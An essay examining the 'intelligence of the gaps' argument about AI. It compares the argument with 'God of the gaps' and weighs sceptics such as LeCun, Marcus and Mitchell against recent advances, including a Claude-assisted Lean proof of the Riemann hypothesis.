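# The "intelligence of the gaps" argument and doubts about human-level AI

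## The argument and the conclusions it could support

"Intelligence of the gaps" is a label for an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). A sceptic points to a gap, meaning a task or ability at which people still do better than the best AI systems, and concludes that machines lack real intelligence or will never match ours. Critics use the label as an accusation, suggesting that the sceptic will have fewer gaps to point to as machines improve. It is modelled on "God of the gaps", an old name for the habit of placing God in whatever science has not yet explained.

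Douglas Hofstadter's opinions about chess show the pattern. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book on minds and self-reference, the cognitive scientist guessed that no chess program would ever beat everyone. A program that good, he thought, would have general intelligence, and might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, took a game from the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won the match, but the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, already considered the prediction "thoroughly disproved". Hofstadter told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought, but "now, I realize it doesn't." He said music and literature have an emotional depth that chess lacks.

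After Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997, people proposed other tests to replace chess. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord preferred the ability to create, and in particular to write fiction, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports. Critics said that chess had been relatively simple and that the true test was the board game Go, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*. In January 2016 Google's DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

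The habit is older than Deep Blue. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, encountered it in the 1960s when he attacked the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. In his rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (online at The Daily Papert), he complains that people told him not to bother with the muddle over chess, since attempts to translate Russian by computer really had run into difficulties.

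### The premises and the charge

Written out, the sceptic's reasoning has this form:

1. The best AI systems cannot do some task, T, as well as people do it.
2. Anything with human-level intelligence could do T as well as people do it.
3. Therefore the best AI systems do not have human-level intelligence.

Some sceptics add a further premise and draw a larger conclusion:

4. The systems fail at T because T needs something that no machine can have.
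5. Therefore no machine will ever have human-level intelligence.

Conclusion 3 follows from premises 1 and 2. But sceptics usually pick T because they believe that only a genuinely intelligent being could do it, which is not one of the premises. Hofstadter believed this about chess. Deep Blue refuted that belief but not its converse, premise 2. It may still be true that any machine with human-level intelligence could learn to play good chess.

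Critics of the sceptics point to the record of that unlisted belief. Sceptics held it about chess, then about Go, and when a machine succeeded, they gave up the belief about that task but kept their conclusion. Critics infer that sceptics are poor judges of what a task requires, which weakens premise 4. They also suspect that the conclusion never rested on the machines' failures, since it survives every success. This suspicion is fair when applied to a person who switched from one task to the other, but less fair when applied to sceptics as a group, because not everyone who named Go in 1997 had once based their case on chess.

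Premise 2 has its own opponents. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, starts from the idea that what is easy or hard for an AI system need not match what is easy or hard for us. We should then expect even a very capable system to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious to us, and such errors alone would not show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. Assuming that a system has broad ability because it scored highly on an IQ test would be a similar mistake to dismissing its general intelligence because of one obvious error.

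### God of the gaps

The older phrase, "God of the gaps", began as a criticism some believers made of others. The evangelist Henry Drummond scolded Christians in his Lowell Lectures of 1893 for searching science for "gaps which they will fill up with God". Ernest Barnes, the Bishop of Birmingham, wrote of a "God of the gaps in human knowledge" in 1933. Many people nevertheless credit the phrase to Charles Coulson, an Oxford mathematician and Methodist leader, who used it in *Science and Christian Belief* (1955).

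These writers had two objections. The German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer gave one in a 1944 letter from a Nazi prison, where he wrote that if knowledge keeps advancing, a God who is found only in the unexplained is always in retreat. Coulson likewise remarked that such gaps have an "unpreventable habit of shrinking". The other objection would hold even if no gap ever shrank. Drummond and Coulson believed that God was present in the whole of nature or nowhere, so they thought it was a mistake to look for him only in what was still unexplained.

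None of them gave up belief in God. They rejected a bad argument for a conclusion they held on other grounds, and someone could likewise reject the gaps argument about AI and still doubt human-level AI for other reasons. Refuting an argument from gaps removes one reason to doubt that machines will reach the human level, but it doesn't provide a reason to expect that they will.

"Intelligence of the gaps" is a loose label that follows this model and isn't any particular person's theory. Related phrases are also in use, such as "human of the gaps", which Walbert (2026) quotes from the writer L. M. Sacasas.

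The argument is most like the "God of the gaps" when a sceptic treats intelligence as inexplicable. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that most people think creativity requires a magical gift that nobody can explain. They also think that anything a machine does can be explained, so it follows that no machine could create, whatever it produced. Someone who reasons this way finds creativity only in what is unexplained, as the believers did with God, so each explanation of how a work came about leaves less to call creative.

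The two arguments are less alike in other respects. The God of the gaps argument starts from something unexplained, such as how life began, and concludes that God was responsible. Sceptics about AI usually start from a failure that anyone can observe, and the explanation is often known. Davis lists questions that Deep Blue could not answer, such as whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is. The reason was known, since the program could only generate moves.

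The two cases also differ in what closing a gap shows about the past. When biologists explain something that their predecessors could not, they show that the natural explanation was true all along. With AlphaGo, engineers closed a gap by building something new, so people who had called the Go programs of 1997 weak were still right about them.

The comparison does little to weaken premises 1 to 3, but it weakens premise 4 considerably, because that premise can treat ignorance as evidence. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, told Smithsonian magazine that players judge a position partly by analysis and partly by recognising patterns, through a process that "we haven't worked out how to replicate". Concluding from this that the process cannot be replicated would be a God of the gaps error. Diamond did not draw that conclusion, and had expected a machine to succeed within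 about five to ten years, though AlphaGo did so sooner.

### The AI effect

Researchers use the term "AI effect" for the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, as in the retreat from chess to Go to fiction. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb the successes of AI, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they have not solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they tend to regard it as mere computation.

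The best-known formulation is a misquotation. Books and articles give "Tesler's Theorem", named after the computer scientist Larry Tesler, as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler writes in his *CV* that what he actually said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version concerns the name of a research field, and finished work can move to other fields without anyone changing their view of minds. Tesler's own version concerns the concept of intelligence. He explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. McCorduck agreed about the motive and wrote that the central issue is the social definition of "thinking", not the scientific one.

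Recent systems have met the same reception. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. For decades it was the main measure of machine intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it decisively in 2025, and the result barely made the news, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes.

Vanity may explain part of this, but there can also be good reasons to change the test. People who play chess well tend to have a general capacity for thought, so it was reasonable in 1979 to expect the same of machines. Deep Blue was evidence that a machine can play strong chess without that capacity. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* concluded from the match that machines can do all sorts of things that we thought only minds could do. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist,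 suggests that we should marvel at how much computers accomplish "without any genuine intelligence". The psychologist Steven Pinker defends changing the test by arguing that scientists do not set a single, permanent benchmark for an empirical question, and that they need more sensitive tests as they learn more about a phenomenon.

Whether a sceptic is learning or making excuses depends on what they committed to beforehand. Sceptics are doing what Pinker describes if they name an ability, say why the new task measures it better than the old one, and accept in advance what a success would show. Hofstadter, whose *Gödel, Escher, Bach* made Tesler's theorem famous, looks worse by that standard, because when he gave up chess as a test he named the replacements while the machine was winning.

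### What would count as human level

Assessing premise 2 requires a definition of human-level intelligence. Here human-level AI means AI that does as well as people across the range of intellectual tasks. Any use of the term has to specify which people and which tasks, because an average adult and the best specialist in each field set very different standards. Premise 2 is then true by definition for every task in the range, so one real gap is enough to establish 3. That result is modest, because the gap might be small or might soon close.

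Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the term that most companies use, has several rival definitions. GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, gets a different verdict from each of them:

- Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cares about breadth. In Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he argues that AGI arrived with large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, because the set of things one can ask of them is open-ended. Astra qualifies, and so did much weaker models in 2023.
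- Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness cares about how a system learns. A truly intelligent one, he tells Musser, would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, and it would not have to devour the entire internet. Today's models fail this test however well they perform.
- OpenAI's charter, which Scientific American quotes, speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this to Astra, one would have to compare it with human workers across most of the economy and check how much supervision it needs.

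A gap under one definition can be irrelevant under another. For example, the amount of text that Astra learned from is decisive under Bach's definition but irrelevant under the charter's. The choice of definition also has financial consequences. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration that it has.

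The definitions can also become looser, which is the opposite of the AI effect. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance to keep the two apart, whereas the leading laboratories now try to remove it. A company that wants to announce AGI has as much reason to choose a lenient definition as a sceptic has to choose a strict one.

### Not yet, wrong method, never

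A gap might support any of three conclusions. The not-yet claim is that present systems fall short of the human level. The wrong-method claim is that present methods will not reach it, however far engineers extend them. The never claim is that no machine could reach it by any method. People easily shift between these claims because the same statement, such as "computers can't write a good novel", can be used to support all three.

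Go clearly shows the difference between these conclusions. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the game, told *The New York Times* that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of study. That was strong evidence for the claim that computers could not yet play Go well, which was true.

There was also a case for the wrong-method claim, but it had to explain the programs' poor results rather than just cite them. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 200, so a computer cannot work through all the possibilities. Counting the pieces gives a good idea of who is winning in chess, but Go has no such shortcut. A sceptic who concluded that faster versions of the same programs would not be enough had a sound argument. AlphaGo did add something different, using one neural network to propose a handful of promising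 moves and another to judge positions, so that it could stop searching long before the end of the game.

The claim that a computer would never beat the best human Go players was false, and the evidence available in 1997 didn't support it, because the weak programs of the time were only a sample of what people had built so far. Hut himself didn't make that claim. He said it might take a hundred years or longer, and it took nineteen.

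A sceptic needs a principled limit to get from a gap to the never claim, meaning a barrier that logic, mathematics or physics sets for every possible machine. Without one, the claim tends to rest on conviction. A fictional physics student in Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981) is sure that there are things "a computer will never, ever be able to do". John Yen, a researcher at Texas A&M University, sincerely held a version of the claim. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Chess Match Tests Limits Of Computer 'Intelligence'* (1997), he doubted that a computer could duplicate every aspect of human intelligence because "I just don't believe that we can do what God does." His belief does not depend on any gap, so a machine that closed one would give him no reason to drop it.

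In *Artificial Intelligence's Homunculus Problem*, the sceptic William Dembski wants a good reason to think that a sharp divide between machine and human intelligence will remain however far hardware and software advance. He declines to call his case a strict impossibility argument, and he concedes that critics of such arguments can point to many things once thought impossible, such as human flight, that people later achieved.

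## The sceptics' case from the gaps that remain

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Two days later Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived (El Cronista, 2026). Yann LeCun, who developed the type of neural network behind much of modern computer vision and now leads the start-up AMI Labs, replied that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", meaning a car that can drive itself in all conditions. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without any training, and he called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, 2026).

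The proof itself appears to be right. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a mathematical argument. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, certified the proof the next day, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Such software can only confirm that the code proves the statement it contains, so the communities also had to check that this statement was the Riemann Hypothesis. They took the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, and two independent tools found that Alpöge had proved exactly that version. Several separate checking programs then accepted the proof, including two that are mathematically guaranteed not to accept a false one.

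Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a further check and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so the listing is not a sign of doubt.

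It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he says, and supplied key steps, some of which he could not yet explain. The proof is strong evidence of what an expert and a model can do together on a problem already stated precisely, but weaker evidence of what a model could do alone.

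LeCun did not need to dispute any of this. If superintelligence means surpassing people at every kind of task, one real gap is enough to show that Musk was wrong. But such a gap supports only the not-yet claim, and LeCun believes the stronger wrong-method claim. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said that large language models (LLMs) are not a viable path to systems with humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026).

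LeCun doesn't claim that AI will never be smarter than people, although journalists have attributed that view to him. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* (April 2024) opens by reporting that he holds it, then quotes him as saying, "Eventually, machines will surpass human intelligence".

### One missing ability

If AI systems fell short of people in a dozen unrelated ways, engineers could deal with them one at a time, and a sceptic's list of gaps would be little more than a list of jobs to do. LeCun has a better argument than that, because he thinks the gaps are symptoms of a single missing ability. An argument of this kind has the following steps:

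1. Present systems do worse than people at driving anywhere, at housework, at learning on the job and at long stretches of unsupervised work.
2. They do worse at all of these because they lack one ability.
3. Engineers usually close a gap by adding data or software suited to that task, which does not supply the missing ability.
4. So the ability will still be missing after the gap has closed, and other tasks will expose its absence.

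Pointing to closed gaps does not answer this argument, since step 3 allows for them. The argument is also not a "God of the gaps" argument, provided that the sceptic says what ability is missing and how to tell whether a machine has acquired it. LeCun says what the ability is and is trying to build it. He has raised over $1 billion for the attempt, so he has money at stake, as do Musk and Anthropic on the other side.

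He means the ability to use a "world model", which he defined in a lecture at Brown University as a model that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that will follow (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026). A system with a world model can plan by imagining various actions, predicting the result of each, and picking the sequence that leads to its goal. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) used the example of travelling from his office at New York University to Paris. At the highest level, the plan is to reach an airport and catch a plane. Reaching the airport means finding a taxi, which means getting down to the street, which means standing up from the chair. Each step of the larger plan becomes the goal of a smaller one. People plan this way without effort.

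An LLM gives a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary, picks one, and repeats the process with the longer text. LeCun thinks this method works for language because the options are finite, but fails for the physical world. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he considers a system that predicts the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel, as the camera pans across a room. It can't know what will come into view, so it produces a blurry average of the possibilities. People who see someone drop a bottle expect it to fall and perhaps to splash, but they don't try to predict each droplet. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts a scene into an abstract description and predicts the next description, leaving out unpredictable details.

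There is a serious objection to his account of LLMs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network can only become very good at predicting text by learning about the things the text describes, and so acquires a world model. LLMs plainly learned grammar without anyone programming it in, so the lack of a programmed world model doesn't show that they have none. The disagreement is therefore about two questions that next-token training doesn't settle: how much of the physical world a system can recover from descriptions of it, and whether the system can use what it has recovered to plan.

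LeCun's own predictions are a better test, and some of them look bad. His Harvard slides listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things LLMs are not good for. One slide demonstrated Meta's image generator with a request for a picture of a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis at a blackboard with the help of an intelligent robot. Less than three years later, a mathematician proved the hypothesis with the help of an LLM. LeCun mentioned driving and robots in his reply to Musk, but not mathematics.

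He also offered a formula in 2024 to show that LLMs were "doomed". Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. If one token in a thousand goes wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens will be correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. If the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof had come out in one pass, the chance of an error in any single line would have had to be below about one in 25 million to give even odds of success.

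The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that no one corrects them. It models one way of producing text and does not prove that errors are unavoidable. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, so a system that works with Lean can make thousands of mistakes and try again after each.

LeCun's slide describes the problem as not fixable "without a major redesign", so he could say that an LLM working with a proof checker is a redesigned system. But if every successful addition counts as a redesign, the claim that present methods won't reach the human level can never be proved false. To make the claim worth arguing about, sceptics have to specify which additions still count as present methods. A more useful point for them is that mathematics has an unusually good checker, and nothing comparable exists for clearing a dinner table.

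### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun supports his diagnosis with a calculation about data. He argues that a child takes in a great deal of data, mostly through the eyes, and that this gives people the understanding of the physical world that LLMs lack. This challenges the usual complaint that AI systems need far more data than children do.

In the recent version of the sum, which Kiến Thức sets out, a typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens of roughly 3 bytes each. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years of life and receives about 2 megabytes (MB) of visual data a second. In 2024 LeCun used different figures. Redoing both sums gives the following results, in terabytes (TB, a trillion bytes):

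| | LeCun's 2024 figures | His recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the model | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 TB | 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 TB |
| Vision for the child | 57.6 million seconds × 20 MB = 1,152 TB | 57.6 million seconds × 2 MB = 115 TB |
| Child's total divided by model's | about 58 | about 1.9 |

The arithmetic in the recent comparison is correct, though Kiến Thức rounds the child's total down to nearly 100 TB. But the result has changed a lot. In 2024 LeCun said that a four-year-old had seen 50 times more data than an LLM, and in Paris in 2026 he put the two at about the same amount. He estimated that training sets had tripled in size, but most of the change comes from his estimate of the optic nerve's data rate, which he cut to a tenth of the earlier figure. That earlier figure was 20 MB a second, based on 2 million nerve fibres carrying about 10 bytes a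 second each, and he also gave it in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Other estimates for the optic nerve range from about 1 to 10 megabits a second, which would give the child between 7 and 72 TB. At the bottom of that range, the child would have seen only about an eighth as much data as the model has read.

So the ratio is too uncertain to rely on much, but LeCun's argument doesn't depend on it. It depends only on a child's sensory data not being negligible next to a model's text, which holds for every figure above. That is a fair correction to people who compare the two by counting words. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, as LeCun assumed in 2024, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens has read about 250,000 times as many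 words as the child has heard. Yet the child may have taken in more bytes of data than the model.

The calculation does not show that the extra bytes make the child intelligent. A camera pointed at a blank wall for four years would also record many bytes. LeCun grants that video is redundant but thinks it is still dense with information about how objects behave. That is plausible, but a byte count cannot establish it.

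Blind children are a harder problem for LeCun. His total for a child's data comes entirely from the optic nerve. Blind children get none of that data, yet they learn language largely without issue, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), which reports on a competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to a child's. However, the report also links visual experience to faster language learning. LeCun could reply that blind children explore the world by touch, sound and movement, and that he is concerned more with physical understanding than with language. Both points are reasonable, but they imply that the optic nerve's data rate was never the important quantity.

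The 2024 slides also include a figure that matters more than the ratio. People upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. If human-level AI needs a child's visual experience, engineers already have enormous amounts of it, so they must lack the methods for learning from it.

Researchers have tried to measure that shortage. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021) describes an experiment in which algorithms learned from about 1,300 hours (54 days) of unlabelled natural video. The researchers then adjusted the algorithms using about 1% of the labelled training pictures from ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that the best methods of the time would need between a million and a billion years of such video to match people on the test. Even the lower figure is nearly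 seven million times the amount of video used, so the estimate is unreliable, but it does suggest that those methods learned far less from a given amount of video than children do.

A later experiment points the other way. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) compared newborn chicks with vision transformers, which apply the type of network used in LLMs to images. The researchers gave both the same restricted visual world, containing a single object, and the networks learned to recognise objects about as well as one would expect of the chicks. They also estimated that a newborn awake for half of its first day receives some 430,000 images, or ten a second. This suggests that the architecture does not inherently need more data than an animal brain. However, recognising one object is much simpler than driving or doing housework, and the experiment matched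 the surroundings of chick and network, not the number of images each received.

### The learner driver

People who replied to LeCun's post in November made two objections. One was that "the 17 year old had 17 years of training" before the first driving lesson. This is true, but it is also LeCun's own theory. He thinks teenagers learn to drive quickly because they already have a model of how objects move, so they only need the 20 hours to learn what is new about a car.

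A teenager's 17 years of experience also explain less of the gap than they seem to. At LeCun's rate of 4,000 waking hours a year, they come to about 68,000 hours. He says that Musk, whose company Tesla collects video from its customers' cars, has billions of hours. Even one billion would be nearly 15,000 times the teenager's total. Road video is less varied than a childhood, and a camera on a car never picks anything up or knocks anything over, which could account for some of the difference. But anyone who explains the difference this way accepts LeCun's point that the kind of experience matters, along with what the learner can do with it.

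The other objection was that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers. LeCun's wording is consistent with this. Engineers grade automated driving from 0 to 5. A taxi that needs no driver but works only in certain areas or conditions is at level 4, and level 5 has no such restrictions.

LeCun's comparison is still uneven, because he holds the car to a higher standard than the teenager. Twenty hours of practice may be enough to pass a driving test, but they don't make someone a safe driver on a mountain road in a blizzard, and we don't conclude from this that new drivers lack a world model. Machines may already match a new driver at ordinary driving in a city they have been prepared for. They are still far from learning to drive with 20 hours of practice, and the taxis aren't evidence otherwise, since the companies that run them needed years of development and vast amounts of data.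 The missing-ability argument is about this difference in learning, so LeCun would do better to keep the 20 hours and drop level 5.

### Unreliable generalisation

Like LeCun, the psychologist Gary Marcus offers a single diagnosis. He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond the examples they learned from. In an experiment in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers, so that 1010 gives 1010 and 0100 gives 0100. All the training examples are even numbers, which end in 0. Anyone shown a few examples will copy 1111 correctly, but the network tends to answer 1110, because it has only seen 0 in the last place and has learned to put 0 there.

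Adding odd numbers to the training data would fix this failure, but it would not show that the network had learned the rule "copy the input". The fault might return with longer numbers or another pattern missing from the training data. This is a small example of step 3 of the missing-ability argument. Today's LLMs are much larger than Marcus's example and learn from much of the written record, so the same fault should be rarer in them and harder to find, even if its cause remains. Good results on familiar kinds of task don't show whether the cause is gone or the training data just covers more cases, which is why sceptics put so much weight on novel tasks. François Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill at learning new tasks rests on similar reasoning. LeCun makes a similar point with a saying he borrows from the psychologist Jean Piaget, quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis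 sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026): "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasises how strange the failures are. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she observes that we can usually predict that a person with one skill will have similar ones, but that this doesn't hold for AI. A system may solve advanced mathematical problems but fail at one for schoolchildren, or answer a question correctly but fail when someone rewords it.

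One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but a system that has learned to associate "but 5 of them" with subtraction may answer 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

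This is good evidence about models from 2025 or earlier, but models have changed so quickly since then that we can't safely assume those of late 2026 have the same weakness. Mitchell writes that such failures have not gone away as systems progressed, but an old result can't establish that. Irrelevant details mislead schoolchildren too, so a fair test would give the same altered problems to people and to current models.

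Mitchell's more durable point is that a high score doesn't always show the ability a test is meant to measure. She cites a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, partly by detecting whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant lesions. She also reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data. In both cases a gap seemed to have closed, but the ability that people use for the task was still absent. Psychologists who study babies and animals design control experiments to catch this, and Mitchell wants AI researchers to do the same. This particular worry doesn't apply to the Riemann proof, because there was no existing proof to memorise.

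Mitchell traces the failures to differences in how people and LLMs learn. People are curious, act on the world to see what happens, have bodies, and care about the consequences of what they do, whereas an LLM learns by predicting text that others wrote. This diagnosis is broader than LeCun's and harder to test. If a machine without a body or desires became a reliable driver, she could say that it drives without humanlike understanding, and nothing she has observed would contradict that. Strange errors alone don't show a lack of intelligence, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues, so she would also have to show that they are frequent or serious enough to matter for the task.

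Marcus's claim is easier to connect with ability, and Sutskever, who built these models, lends it support. Mitchell quotes him as saying in the autumn of 2025: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." He called it "a very fundamental thing". Sutskever also argued that predicting text produces a world model, so he evidently thinks a system can learn a good deal about the world and still generalise badly from it. If he is right, LeCun and Marcus have identified different faults, and fixing one might not fix the other.

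### Optimists with the same list

Many people who expect human-level AI soon agree with the sceptics about what is missing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 his estimate was five to ten years. Yet in an April 2026 interview he named several problems researchers still had to solve. Models do not keep learning from experience after training ends, they lose track of important information over long conversations and tasks, and they reason inconsistently, solving hard problems and then making basic logical mistakes.

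His colleague Oriol Vinyals, who helps to lead work on Google's Gemini models, gave a similar list in May 2026. The Decoder reports his view that models were strong at programming and mathematics but still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The Riemann proof came six months later. Whether a breakthrough made jointly with a mathematician counts is debatable, but the proof at least weakens his claim about breakthroughs, though it doesn't affect his claim about learning from experience.

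The agreement between Hassabis and LeCun makes it more likely that the gaps are real, because Hassabis has every reason to play them down. But a list of gaps doesn't establish how long closing them will take. Hassabis expects this to take two or three years, while LeCun told his audience at Brown that "at the very best" we might be convinced within five years that we are on a good path. They disagree about whether extending present methods will close the gaps. Hassabis's confidence comes partly from the progress of AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks with many steps. A sceptic may suspect him of the first-step fallacy, the mistake of assuming that any early progress lies on a continuous path to the goal. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, which is a reason to treat his dates with some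 caution.

### How the open gaps stand

In March 2024 LeCun was already using the example of a teenager learning to drive, and he repeated it almost word for word in November 2026. The gap has narrowed in practice, since cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. By his standard it has not closed, because the cars got there through long development rather than by learning as a teenager does.

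His claims about robots are harder to score. The November post mentions what an eight-year-old can do but doesn't name a task. The 2024 slides were more specific, saying that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher in minutes, and can learn to clear the table "in one shot". That could be a proper test if someone specified an unfamiliar kitchen, a single demonstration and a limit on breakages. A robot that performed well in a kitchen it had practised in for months would not pass. LeCun reports that AMI's video models can already detect physically impossible events on screen. This is some progress towards the understanding he wants, although detecting such events is much easier than handling objects.

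**Learning from experience.** Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after training has ended. LLMs lack it because a separate program adjusts the strengths of the connections in the network after each prediction during training, and these adjustments stop when the company releases the model. If a user corrects a mistake, the model will take the correction into account as long as it remains in the text being processed, but the network doesn't change. Most jobs require employees to remember corrections from one day to the next.

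Longer inputs and stored notes reduce the inconvenience, so the gap is narrowing for users. Whether the underlying ability is improving depends on how much a system can learn from a few examples. In language, models are still far behind children. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* starts from the premise that children are "incredibly data-efficient language learners" and that language models are not. By Frank's figures, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 8,000 tokens for every word a five-year-old has heard. LeCun's recent figure for a typical model's training data is 40 times GPT-3's. By this measure the gap has grown, because companies found it easier to add text than to make do with less. Their choice doesn't prove that a model couldn't learn from less text.

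**Long and open-ended work.** Mitchell argues that jobs are more than collections of separate tasks, because workers have to understand how the tasks relate to one another and adapt when something changes. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years. Mitchell writes that ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything that software engineers do "end-to-end", a prediction that can soon be checked.

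Research is a good test of this kind of work because the researcher has to decide what is worth trying as well as carry it out. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave two unpublished machine learning research questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

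Two cases are a small sample, and the original researchers may have been especially strict about work on their own subject. Still, the agents' task differed from the Riemann proof, where Alpöge chose the approach himself, the problem was 167 years old and exactly stated, and he could use Lean to check each step. The agents had to choose their own approach to a question with no such checker. They completed the engineering, so their weakness seems to lie in judging what would make a convincing result. The study is a single measurement from July 2026, so it can't show whether the gap is narrowing.

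### Whether the gaps have one cause

Some of these gaps do seem related. Learning to drive in 20 hours, clearing a table after one demonstration and improving at a job all require learning a lot from a little experience. A system that generalised as well as people do would probably improve at all three. This is the best evidence for step 2 of the argument, and it fits Marcus's diagnosis at least as well as LeCun's.

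Other gaps have more ordinary explanations. A released model does not learn from its users because its connections stay fixed. A company might keep them fixed even if it had a good method for updating them, since a changing model would be harder to test and control. Level 5 driving is difficult partly because the standard covers every road and every kind of weather. Neither explanation involves a missing ability that would also explain the failure on the kiwi problem.

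A rival explanation, which covers most of the evidence, is that AI systems may do best where they can make many attempts and get quick, reliable feedback on each, as they can in Go, programming and formal mathematics. In a kitchen, attempts are slow and mistakes break things. In open-ended research, feedback may take months and experts may disagree about the results. On this account, the gaps come from a shared feature of the tasks, not a defect in the machines. Engineers could then close them by building better simulators and better ways to judge results, without inventing a new kind of system. A sceptic can answer that people manage in kitchens without thousands of attempts, so needing so many, with feedback on each, is itself a defect.

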